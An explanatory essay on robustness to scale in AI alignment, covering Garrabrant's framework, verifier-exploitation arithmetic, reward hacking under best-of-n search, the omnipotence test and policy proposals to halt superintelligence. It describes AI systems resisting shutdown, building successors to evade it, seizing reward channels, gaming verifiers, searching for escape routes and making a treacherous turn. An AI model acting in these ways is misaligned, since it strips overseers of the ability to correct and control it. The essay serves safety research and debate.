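# Whether to build an AGI that is not robust to scale, and what it means to choose that knowingly

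## What robustness to scale means, and what it is to do without it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single task such as chess. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills, and scores systems with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. Capability is how good a system is at achieving whatever it aims at, which depends on how well it predicts, how many options it finds, and how long a plan it can carry through. Alignment is a separate property, and means that the system aims at what its designers intended.

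Good behaviour from a weak system is ambiguous evidence, because the system may have the right aims or may lack the means to act on the wrong ones. If it only lacks the means, its good behaviour gives no assurance once it gains them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by requiring an alignment safety case to show that the system will not, of its own accord, take a course that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so".

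A design without this weakness is called robust to scale. The term comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale*, posted on 21 February 2018 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Garrabrant asked that a proposal for an AI still work when the AI's level of capability changes, or at least fail gracefully. He split the property into three kinds, whose names are still in use. In a later review, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the post a valuable addition to the vocabulary of AI risk.

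### The three kinds

A system is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on its being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant described two ways to lack this robustness. In the first, designers expect an AI to do its task in a particular way, but a more capable version finds a disastrous route that nobody thought of. In the second, designers give an AI an incentive to do one thing and add restrictions, so that the best remaining way of doing it has a side effect they like. A more capable version gets around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. To invent an example, suppose a firm rewards an AI for closing customer complaints but lets it close one only when the customer agrees. A weak system's easiest way to win agreement is to fix the problem. Under the same reward and rule, a stronger system may find wording that wins agreement without fixing the problem.

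Garrabrant's check is to imagine that the system really did maximise the thing it optimises, and to ask what would follow. The trouble usually lies in a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want and can come apart from it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical form of this for methods such as best-of-n, in which a language model produces n answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Under quite general conditions, as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. In the harmful case it rises up to a "hacking threshold" and falls from there on. A developer who has only tested below the threshold has seen nothing but improvement. (Quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, are one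 attempt to hold back from the extreme.)

Robustness to scaling down means that a system's safety does not depend on its being strong enough to get things right. Garrabrant accepted that a weakened system might stop working, as long as it failed without doing damage. His example is an AI that predicts humans and uses the predictions to decide what to do. At full strength, its predictions are exact, and it takes only actions the predicted humans would approve of. A weaker version makes small errors in its predictions. If the design combines many predicted humans, these errors may multiply until the system is optimising for some seemingly random goal. For example, in a chain of 100 predicted people where a single error spoils the result, reducing the accuracy of each prediction from 99.99% to 99% reduces the chance of a correct result from about 99% to about 37%.

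One reader of Garrabrant's post thought scaling down was less of a worry, since developers can often test whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. Another reader, adamShimi, commented on the post and reduced the issue to whether the design breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works only in that limit.

Measurements on existing models do not show whether scaling up or scaling down is more dangerous. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models of the same family on tasks that pressured an agent to hit a performance target. In the gpt-oss family, 12.5% of cases went from safe with the 20-billion-parameter model to unsafe with the 120-billion one. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and only 1.2%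 of cases went the other way. These comparisons isolate the effect of size only if training was otherwise the same within each family, which outsiders cannot check. Even so, they give some reason to doubt that a safety result at one size carries over to the next.

Robustness to relative scale means that safety does not depend on the parts of a system being about equally capable. Garrabrant's example is an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the planner improves and the verifier does not, the planner may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Garrabrant and Abram Demski later gave an example from ordinary machine learning in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a generative adversarial network, one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The two train against each other, and training can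 fail when either gets too strong, because the contest no longer provides a signal to learn from.

The parts can also be separate AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a weaker AI supervising a stronger one as a game between unequal players. Each player has a rating, as in chess, and the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability of both.

adamShimi was not convinced that relative scale is as basic as the other two kinds, because parts that developers train in the same way have no general reason to differ much in strength. The answer that another commenter gave concerns asymmetric games. Finding a flaw in a plan and hiding one are different skills, and the same training may improve one faster than the other.

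### A planner and its verifier in numbers

A simple calculation, which doesn't describe any real system, illustrates how a gap between planner and verifier creates risk. Suppose each bad plan gets past the verifier with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N bad plans gets through is then 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Bad plans submitted | Chance that one passes, p = 0.001 | Chance that one passes, p = 0.0001 |
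|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

If p is 0.001, the verifier has about a 1% chance of approving at least one of 10 bad plans, but it will almost certainly approve at least one of 10,000, even though the verifier itself hasn't changed. Making it ten times more accurate only lets it handle ten times as many bad plans at the same risk. To keep the risk at 1% against 10,000 bad plans, its error rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

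The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the mistakes cluster, so that the verifier either catches every bad plan of a given type or misses them all, extra plans of that type add little risk and the table overstates the danger. The table understates the danger if the planner learns where the verifier is weak, because p then goes up.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured something close to this on simulated robots. At each decision, a robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator, used as the verifier, predicted where each would lead. In one analysis, the researchers deliberately blurred the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres, discarded every sequence the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and chose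 the remaining one with the best task score. This procedure picked an action that actually broke a safety constraint in 95 decisions when choosing among five candidates, and in 161 when choosing among 75 at the same decision points.

That is a rise of 70% for fifteen times as many candidates, far less than independent errors could produce. Some of the rise may also reflect decision points where none of the first five candidates looked safe, since the researchers left such points out of the count. In the pooled results, across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from one candidate to 75 under a rule that weighed safety against progress lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free verifier, the share fell to 4.5%. The flawed verifier therefore helped on average, but lost most of the safety that the wider search could have provided.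 It did harm on some tasks. In the hardest set involving simulated human hands, which Khattar and colleagues picked out because it showed the effect strongly, violations rose from 10% at 30 candidates to 18% at 75.

A verifier that never passes a bad plan avoids this problem, because p is zero and so is every entry in the table. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes perfect from imperfect verifiers for AI systems that keep producing answers until one passes a check. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so more attempts do no harm. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code, accept some wrong programs, and further attempts don't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. Most domains have nothing like a proof checker. The paper also reports that stronger models had a smaller share of wrong programs among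 those that passed. A better planner facing a fixed verifier is therefore not always more dangerous; it depends on whether the added strength goes into better plans or into a wider search through whatever the verifier accepts.

### The sentence at issue

Near the top of his post, Garrabrant allowed that designers might choose to build an AGI that is not robust to scale, and that this may sometimes be the right choice. If they build one, he wrote, "we should at least realize that we are doing that".

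The permission and the duty are logically independent. Someone who thinks no one should ever build such a system can still fully accept the duty, since builders who know what they are doing are at least easier to argue with. Someone else might grant the permission but doubt that the duty achieves much, because a flawed system is no safer when its owner is well informed. Garrabrant defended neither claim at length, and said the post was meant to communicate, not to persuade.

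How much the duty demands is also open. On a weak reading, it requires only that someone in the project be aware of the gap. The later essay for MIRI is stricter. It says that a proposal can survive a lack of robustness, but that without it "you need strong reason to think you're at the right scale", so the project must justify its belief about scale as well as be aware of the gap. An intermediate reading, which one can call explicit acceptance, requires a recorded decision to build a non-robust design. The record states the design's capability range (the span of capability over which its safety method is claimed to work) and what happens outside it. A commenter on the post offered as a model his own designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They hold at any scale provided the assumptions about the oracle's confinement are true, and fail otherwise, so anyone worried about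 the designs knows which assumptions to check.

Proposals that did not seem strongly robust to scale made Garrabrant "very worried about the plan", partly because he thought AI was early on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first and then steeply. Large differences in capability can arrive quickly on such a curve, so he expected the scaled-up versions to actually be built. But he concedes at the end of the post that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that people may have to depend on systems that lack much of it and take care not to push them too far. The hacking threshold gives one exact meaning to "too far". It also shows why the advice is hard to follow, since the threshold depends on the true reward, which developers usually cannot measure directly.

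### Proposing, building, deploying and scaling

"Doing without robustness" can mean several different acts, and an argument for one may not apply to another. The mildest is to propose a flawed design. One reader of Garrabrant's post argued that people should still share a proposal that is safer than current practice in some respects but does not hold at every scale, with its failure modes marked so that others can find and perhaps fix the flaws. He was thinking of a newcomer with a bright but flawed idea who reads the post, sees that the idea does not scale, and scraps something that more experienced people could have saved. Another reader replied that admitting a fault at the outset can make it awkward for others to press it. The case for proposing is strong because no system is running, so a bad proposal only takes up some of its readers' time.

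Building the system is a different act, even inside a laboratory, because the designers may not learn how capable it is until after training. Deployment exposes the system to situations that no test included. Users also come to rely on it, and it becomes harder to withdraw. Continuing to scale is a further step, which developers can easily take without noticing. Each increase in capability brings the system closer to the point where its unchanged safety method stops working, so permission to build at one level of capability does not extend to the next.

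In practice, deploying a system can be hard to separate from scaling it. In the robot experiments, the control model was fixed throughout, but the operator made the search stronger by drawing more candidates while the robot ran. Any system that does better with more computing time can be strengthened in the same way. A developer who has promised not to train a more capable model can therefore still end up running a more capable system.

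### Degrees of robustness

Robustness is also a matter of degree. The least robust designs fail just above today's level, like the verifier that handles 10 bad plans but fails well before 10,000. More robust methods would survive several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims higher, for safe access to the main benefits of a minimal superintelligence, an AI that only just counts as vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task. He places "safety at all scales" above that target, since it covers the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. He also notes an even stricter version, in which the same techniques must work at every scale.

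It is not clear that any design is robust at every scale. One commenter on Garrabrant's post, drawing on the study of complex systems, remarked that most properties that look independent of scale turn out to hold only over some orders of magnitude. If this is also true of safety methods, every AGI will be non-robust in the strict sense that its designers can claim it is safe only within a limited range of scales. People still disagree about how wide that range must be and how sure the builders must be of staying inside it.

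There are three main answers. The first is to insist on robustness to scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Omni Test* requires a design to stay safe even if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything, and counts any expected harm in that case as a bug to fix, however unlikely the case. The second, which Carlsmith favours, is to settle for methods that work over the next range of capability, then have the AI systems they make safe help with the range after that. The third is to build a task-directed AGI and use it for a single purpose without scaling it further. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system as one that follows human orders of limited scope using bounded effort and resources.

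## The case for refusing designs that fail at higher capability

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky describes a thought experiment in which an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If running its code would then lead to disaster, its designers have written something that in a sense tries to hurt them and fails only because it is too ignorant or too weak. Yudkowsky calls this a bug even if the AI never becomes nearly that powerful, because the designers chose how to use the computing power and could have written different code.

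A design that would not make good use of unlimited power can still pass if it fails safely, for example by detecting that something strange has happened, saving its state and stopping. Yudkowsky compares two ways to guard against a sudden gain in capability. In the first, programmers watch the AI and press a pause button if it improves unexpectedly, which works only if they react faster than it improves. In the second, the AI measures its own improvement and suspends itself after a set amount until a programmer approves. If the second design works as intended, it is safe even when the whole gain takes a millisecond. He prefers whitelists to blacklists for the same reason. A more capable AI can find dangerous plans that nobody thought to blacklist, whereas a whitelist permits only the kinds of plan that users have approved.

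*Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, an AI alignment reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the general rule behind the test, which is that designers should never put an AGI and its operators in conflict. Suppose developers don't want an AI to reach the internet. If they only disconnect its computer, the AI may still search for a way out, and their safety depends on the search finding nothing. They would have to anticipate every route, even using the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Under the principle, they would start with an AI that wouldn't try to use the internet even if it had a connection. They would still disconnect it, much as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down. But they would consider the design a failure as soon as the AI began searching for a way out, whether or not it found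 one.

### The comparison with computer security

Yudkowsky thinks AGI resembles computer security more than bridge-building, which is a reason to test a design by supposing omnipotence even though most engineers focus on the failures they expect. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, he imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. A random input then has about a one in 10^2,300 chance of being bad, and testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may still find one. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, hostile or not, can push a program into states its designers never pictured, and an AGI contains such a process.

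The dialogue's main example is a password file. A cautious programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key, and might go on to hide seven keys in seven places. An attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly probably gets them all. A security professional stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password. This design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file, which the programmer was trying to defend. Under the omnipotence test, an AGI design should likewise not depend on the assumption that the AI will stay weak.

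This is also why security engineers fix flaws that seem purely theoretical. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security flaw, however unusual the circumstances. In a hypothetical example, NASA engineers find that a space probe's software would crash if seven planets lined up. They would fix it even if no such alignment were due during the mission, because the crash shows that the code can go outside its intended bounds, and they can't tell which other situations would expose the same fault. In a real case, companies sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control. Someone registered it and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this without foreseeing it, simply by using a domain they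 controlled.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the damage a failure does. Arbital accepts that the makers of a word processor may sensibly wait for a customer to complain before they fix an exotic bug. One reader of Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), went further and defended lax security at banks. Banks lose some money to fraud each year, reimburse their customers, and spend much less on prevention than security experts would like. That may be a reasonable choice, because the losses are small and recoverable. Refusing to build an AGI on similar grounds therefore requires showing, without help from the comparison with computer security, that the loss could be total and that the first dangerous system may leave no chance to try again.

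Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection, about costs, in a comment on Arbital's page. He argued that some approaches to controlling AI look certain to fail for practical reasons, such as making systems 100 times as expensive to run. He thought researchers who concentrate on theoretical flaws have less time for these problems, so they replace one kind of failure with another. He preferred to find some workable approaches first and become stricter later, and guessed that the same order would have suited early cryptography. This is a reasonable argument about what researchers should study first, but a much weaker one for building an AGI with a flaw that its designers already know about.

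Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can become stricter after they have built the system. In the sequel he argues that programmers can't add security afterwards, because every part that an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with those, needs to be robust. He estimates that security adds 50% or two years to a novel project, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic minimum. The product will also do less. He estimates that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a more popular operating system, does. If AGI is similar, a developer who builds a non-robust system first, planning to make it robust later, will probably have to start again.

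### How strong search magnifies small errors

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses a mathematical example to argue that rare cases are a worry in AI, because strong search makes very unlikely results likely. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. No number above 1 is known to do this in bases 2 through 6, though nobody has proved that none exists. People have checked every number up to 2,000 digits, and longer numbers are even less likely to qualify. Garrabrant would rather bet that no such number exists than accept a 1% risk to the world. He would also rely on this kind of evidence when dealing with an asteroid or a plague, but not with AI.

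In Garrabrant's first example, a computer draws numbers at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a draw more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) The largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4.

His second example concerns a small error in the objective. The computer draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499, then does the same with 0.501. With n draws, the chance that the chosen number is below a target of 0.499 is exactly ½ × 0.998^n, and the chance that it is above a target of 0.501 is the same.

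| Number of draws | Chance that the largest normal draw exceeds 4 | Chance of choosing a number above the target, target 0.499 | Chance of choosing a number above the target, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 27% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A designer who meant to write 0.501 but wrote 0.499 would hardly notice the mistake when testing a weak version that makes ten draws. With 10,000 draws, the computer would almost always choose a number close to 1, when the designer wanted one close to 0.

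However, search can only find what exists. One reviewer of Garrabrant's essay complained that its opening puzzle works against his argument, since no amount of intelligence will produce a number that doesn't exist. Some safety claims may be similar, such as the claim that the proof checker never accepts an invalid proof.

More search can still find better options when the scores contain errors. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and the same spread. An option with a score of 10 then has an expected true value of 5, and one with a score of 20 has an expected true value of 10, so half of the apparent gain is real. But if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and the true values do not, more search eventually stops helping. The very highest scores come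 almost entirely from error, and the expected true value of the chosen option falls back towards that of one picked at random.

The argument depends on how errors behave at the extremes, where developers have the least data. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a stronger search may reach whole classes of options that the measure gets systematically wrong. Garrabrant wants people to understand AI about as well as engineers understand steam engines or rockets. He does not demand certainty, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

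### Why the strength of the search may change

An error that appears only under strong search is harmless if the search stays weak. Garrabrant expected search to get stronger because he placed AI early on a logistic curve, where growth is close to exponential and the ceiling is far off. A system at 1% of the ceiling would reach 50% in less than seven of its early doubling times. A safety method tested at the start would have to keep working throughout that 50-fold increase in whatever capability the curve measures.

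Early data cannot establish how far capability will rise, because logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost the same near the beginning. That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about relying on a low ceiling. Abram Demski also doubts that developers can measure capability well enough to keep within a limit.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. He does expect fast gains, and has pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from scratch and in less than a day surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. But when someone in MIRI's dialogue told him that an AGI seemed unlikely to gain power overnight, he answered, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!" He thinks code is wrong if it would hurt people under some value of an unknown quantity, however unlikely that value seems.

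People who would refuse designs that fail at higher capability want nobody to build a hostile superintelligence in the first place. They treat bunkers and disconnected computers as insurance against a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hopeless to try to build defences strong enough to hold such a system. Arbital's page adapts a remark by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to distinguish security against a little brother, against major governments and against superintelligences, and calls the last unobtainable. Even if it could be obtained, people would struggle to know that they had it. A security professional asked to design an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should reply that the fate of the world must not depend on it.

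### Whether real systems would go to extremes

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, shares the aim of never building a powerful hostile system but thinks this will be easier to achieve. He doubts that useful AI will ruthlessly pursue a single goal. Such a system would keep breaking rules of common sense, so developers would find it useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. A useful system must somehow have learned those rules, and Shah expects it to act as though it were uncertain about its goal, which would discourage extreme plans. If a system gives equal weight to ten possible goals, a bizarre plan that scores 100 on one goal and −50 on each of the other nine averages −35, so it loses to a modest plan that scores 5 on all ten. A system that learns from people may also pick up their dislike of risk, and it should easily learn that they don't want to die.

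Some evidence from machine learning supports his view. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, intensively to predict text, but GPT-3 does not behave as though it wanted text to be predictable. If someone asks it to choose its own training data, it does not pick the easiest possible examples. Intense selection for a measure therefore need not produce a system that pursues that measure.

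It is less clear what training does produce. Christiano thought it reasonable to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that ordinary training might yield a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured the people who left the most descendants, yet people ended up with no explicit drive to spread their genes and needed science to discover what had selected them. The example partly supports Shah, because people do not ruthlessly maximise their number of descendants. But selection for one thing still produced minds that want others, which partly supports Yudkowsky, since training for caution might likewise produce something that only looks cautious in training.

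Averaging over possible goals has a similar weakness. It works in the invented example because the bizarre plan scores badly on nine of the ten goals. If all ten omit the same harm, the system can still choose a plan that causes it, however uncertain it is about which goal is right. The mild behaviour of present systems does not settle whether more powerful ones will be mild too, because critics of Shah's view expect extreme behaviour only from systems powerful enough to gain by it.

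Shah accepts that a safety method which survives a surprise increase in capability would be better, other things being equal. But he thinks it would take far more time and effort, and whether people have that time is an empirical question. He also hopes that failures short of catastrophe will reveal dangers nobody had imagined. All of this depends on progress being gradual. He says that if he became convinced capability would jump, his beliefs would change radically and he would be much less optimistic.

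### Whether any design passes

A program that does nothing passes the omnipotence test, so the test is only informative for designs meant to produce a useful AGI. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, fails it. AIXI chooses actions that maximise the number it receives through a reward channel, which Hutter imagined its makers would control. But as Nick Hay and others pointed out, an AIXI with enough power would get more reward by seizing the channel and guarding it against everyone else. Arbital's page stresses that AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition specifies, not malfunctioning.

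Adding a shutdown button does not solve the problem. An AI with the job of fetching coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Arbital follows several attempts to remove that reason:

- If designers reward the AI for having a button, it gains a reason to make sure nobody presses it.
- If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it gains a reason to stop people from wanting to.
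- If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the button, it may first create another program to finish the job.
- If they try to keep it from thinking about the button at all, they run into the fact that an accurate model of the world includes the button.

An AI that suspends itself after gaining capability has the same problem, because the rest of the system may have a reason to defeat the suspension mechanism.

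Oracles look more promising. Arbital considers an extreme version that reports whether mathematical statements are provable and can send only 20 carefully timed bits, enough for about a million messages. Arbital still leaves room for doubt about this version, because the hardware might leak signals in a way nobody thought of. Confinement also cannot help an oracle with harmful aims pass the omnipotence test, because the test assumes the AI has the power to leave.

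Developers train systems like GPT-3 instead of writing out their aims, so they can't work out from the code what such a system would do with unlimited power. It isn't even clear what it would mean for a system that produces text to choose among all possible outcomes. Some trained system might behave well, but Yudkowsky also counts a lack of assured reliability as a flaw, so a design fails if nobody can show that it would behave well. Present methods may not meet even the weaker demand that a system not search for ways around its restrictions. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) cites OpenAI agents that broke out of containment that summer and into another company's systems.

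No known design for a useful AGI has been shown to be robust to scale. Arbital calls implementing the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem". Yudkowsky proposed deliberately limited systems as an easier target, but the shutdown problem arises for them too. Anyone who refuses every design that fails this test must for now refuse to build AGI at all.

### From a design rule to a demand not to build

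The page on the omnipotence test, which Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2016, told programmers to write different code. MIRI now makes its main demand of governments. Its recent statements concern present methods and their likely results and do not cite the omnipotence test by name, but they reach the same conclusion the test leads to when no design passes.

In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI's researchers say that smarter-than-human AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explicitly ties the danger to method, saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods". MIRI's home page says that survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

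One developer's refusal would do little if others went ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team (2025) therefore propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in capability until development can go on without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse, and would let people keep the safe AI they already have. The team's *New Report* says the agreement centres on limits to the scale of training and restrictions on certain research. These rules would stop work well short of superintelligence because they apply to what goes into a system and don't require anyone to establish first how dangerous the result is.

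Critics have objected that the treaty lacks an exit plan. One defender answered that it would create an international body with the power to change the rules. That answer specifies who would decide to resume, but not what evidence should persuade them. The omnipotence test would be one possible standard, though very strict. Garrabrant's comparison with steam engines and rockets suggests a less strict one.

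In October 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and favoured specialised work such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a narrower ban that covers superintelligence and leaves other AI development alone. He also rejects pacing AI development, which the heads of several AI companies had endorsed, because he argues that a slower pace would still lead to superintelligence. He reports that Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation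 in the United States.

Shah thought countries might coordinate on not building AGI if everyone understood that it would probably kill them. But he thought this would be quite infeasible if all the evidence suggested that the system would work, and it could fail only by turning out more capable than its designers intended. A non-robust design that has passed every test within its capability range would put governments in the second situation.

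## The case for methods that hold only for the next range of capability

Around the start of 2021, Shah and Demski argued online about a training scheme Demski had proposed. In it, an AI would learn from human feedback on its answers, on how to judge answers, on how to judge those judgements, and so on without limit. Demski asked whether any fixed way of interpreting feedback would be good enough at arbitrary levels of capability. Shah replied that developers don't need one. He would have loved such a method but found it less and less plausible that anyone would get it. He preferred to work in a way that lets developers notice when a method stops scaling, fix the problem and continue.

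They agreed about one example, the assumption of Boltzmann rationality, which researchers often make when they train AI on human choices. In this model, people pick better options more often but sometimes slip. The chance that someone picks an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's value to them and β is how reliably they choose. Suppose 70% of people give the wrong answer to a trick question and 30% give the right one. A system that relies on this model will infer that people value the wrong answer more, by ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β, and more data will only make it more confident in this mistake.

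Demski thought the model worked fairly well for existing systems but would give a much stronger system dramatically wrong ideas about what people value, and took this flaw as a reason to look for a method without it. Shah fully agreed about the flaw but said developers should update the model as they scale up, which meant that someone had to replace it in time.

Shah added the condition that developers must still be able to make the repair. This condition fails in a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and acts against its developers once it is strong enough to win. He therefore thought that any argument for safety needs some property that the system keeps as it learns, modifies itself or builds a successor. The property must hold during a pandemic as well as in ordinary times. But it can be a cautious property that makes the system less useful, rather than a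 full grasp of human values, which Shah doubted anyone could specify.

### A list of approved situations

Shah's example of a cautious property is that the system falls back on safe behaviour whenever it leaves a list of approved situations. The design would work like this:

1. Developers choose a safe baseline behaviour and decide in which situations they trust the AI to act.
2. They train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise whether the current situation is on the list.
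3. If it is, the AI acts. If it isn't, the baseline takes over.
4. Developers look for errors in the classifier by testing it, training it on inputs chosen to fool it, and examining its internal computations.
5. They add situations to the list over time.

Suppose a shop uses such an AI for refunds, and the baseline is to pass the customer to staff. If the AI becomes much more capable but the list stays the same, staff will handle many cases the AI could have handled. Shah says "failing to scale" then means the AI couldn't do a task because the list restricted it too much. The shop loses some money and can easily see why.

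This applies Yudkowsky's preference for whitelists to situations instead of plans. It moves much of the danger into the classifier. If the classifier wrongly approves one in 100,000 unlisted situations, and the AI meets a million of them a day, it will act outside its list about ten times a day. Shah suggested that the classifier and the AI could share most of their weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Sharing helps with robustness to relative scale, because the classifier should improve along with the AI. But one flaw could then affect both, and an AI with hidden aims might influence the classifier that checks its permissions.

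Developers can't just keep adding to the list, either. A stronger AI may find harmful plans that a weaker one missed, so they would have to retest the old entries after every large gain in capability. They also need a baseline that is safe for the task. An AI can safely hand a refund to a colleague, but it can't safely stop steering a car at full speed.

### How far each method has to reach

Shah then made a stronger claim, which he thought might be the crux of the disagreement. He believed researchers could develop techniques that keep working through an increase of N orders of magnitude in computing power, model size and data, with N not depending much on the starting point.

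The argument depends heavily on N, the number of orders of magnitude each set of methods lasts, staying the same. If N is 3, each set lasts through a thousandfold increase, and researchers can keep developing new sets indefinitely. But if each set lasted only half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the total would be 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which stays below 6 orders of magnitude however many sets they develop. Shah offered an intuition for his claim, not a proof. One reason to doubt it is that supervision gets harder as the gap between the AI and its human overseers widens, so later methods may not last as long as early ones.

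Risk also accumulates over the steps. When Shah wrote that "we're probably fine" if a system has learned a reasonable notion of being helpful, Demski objected that nobody can build reliable knowledge out of many such judgements. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten steps will go well is about 60%, and at 99% a step it is about 90%. Shah accepted that the phrase was not an adequate argument and said it had been an offhand remark in a newsletter.

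They disagreed more deeply about systems somewhat above human level. Shah thought the idea that strong search amplifies small errors made sense for an arbitrarily powerful AI, but was basically wrong for one whose search isn't vastly stronger than a person's. Demski answered that people can be terrifying too. He argued that society disproportionately rewards small differences at the top, so an AI slightly better than every human author could gain enormous influence, and one inside a laboratory might steer alignment research. Shah replied that Demski was assuming a failure had already happened. Developers would first have trained the system as they liked, inspected its reasoning, tested it in hypothetical situations and used earlier versions to help understand it. Shah expected them to catch any harmful tendency strong enough to matter much. Demski still doubted that developers could know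 how capable the system was, and therefore whether their tools suited it.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan along these lines for Google DeepMind. The plan aims to prevent harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. The paper uses the example of an AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it makes five assumptions about how AI will develop.

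| Assumption | What it means for safety work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which AI improves through learning and search with more computing power and data | Safety methods can build on present training methods |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | People can't be the only overseers, so AI has to help with checking |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Developers must be able to apply the methods at short notice |
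| AI that does research may greatly speed up AI progress | Safety research may have to speed up too |
| General capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort | Methods need to cover only foreseeable capability |

The argument depends most on the last of these, approximate continuity, which is why Shah and colleagues say their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They plan for what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave anything more powerful until later. If progress under the current paradigm stalled, they think their plan would fail fairly gracefully, since the dangers would recede too. If a different paradigm replaced the current one, they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally.

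Methods that hold only for the next range of capability don't require perfectly smooth progress. They can tolerate sudden improvements if these are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success, and each affect a narrow skill while other weaknesses still limit the system. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and at some point an adequate margin becomes impractical. Whether AI has progressed smoothly enough for these methods to work is a separate, empirical question.

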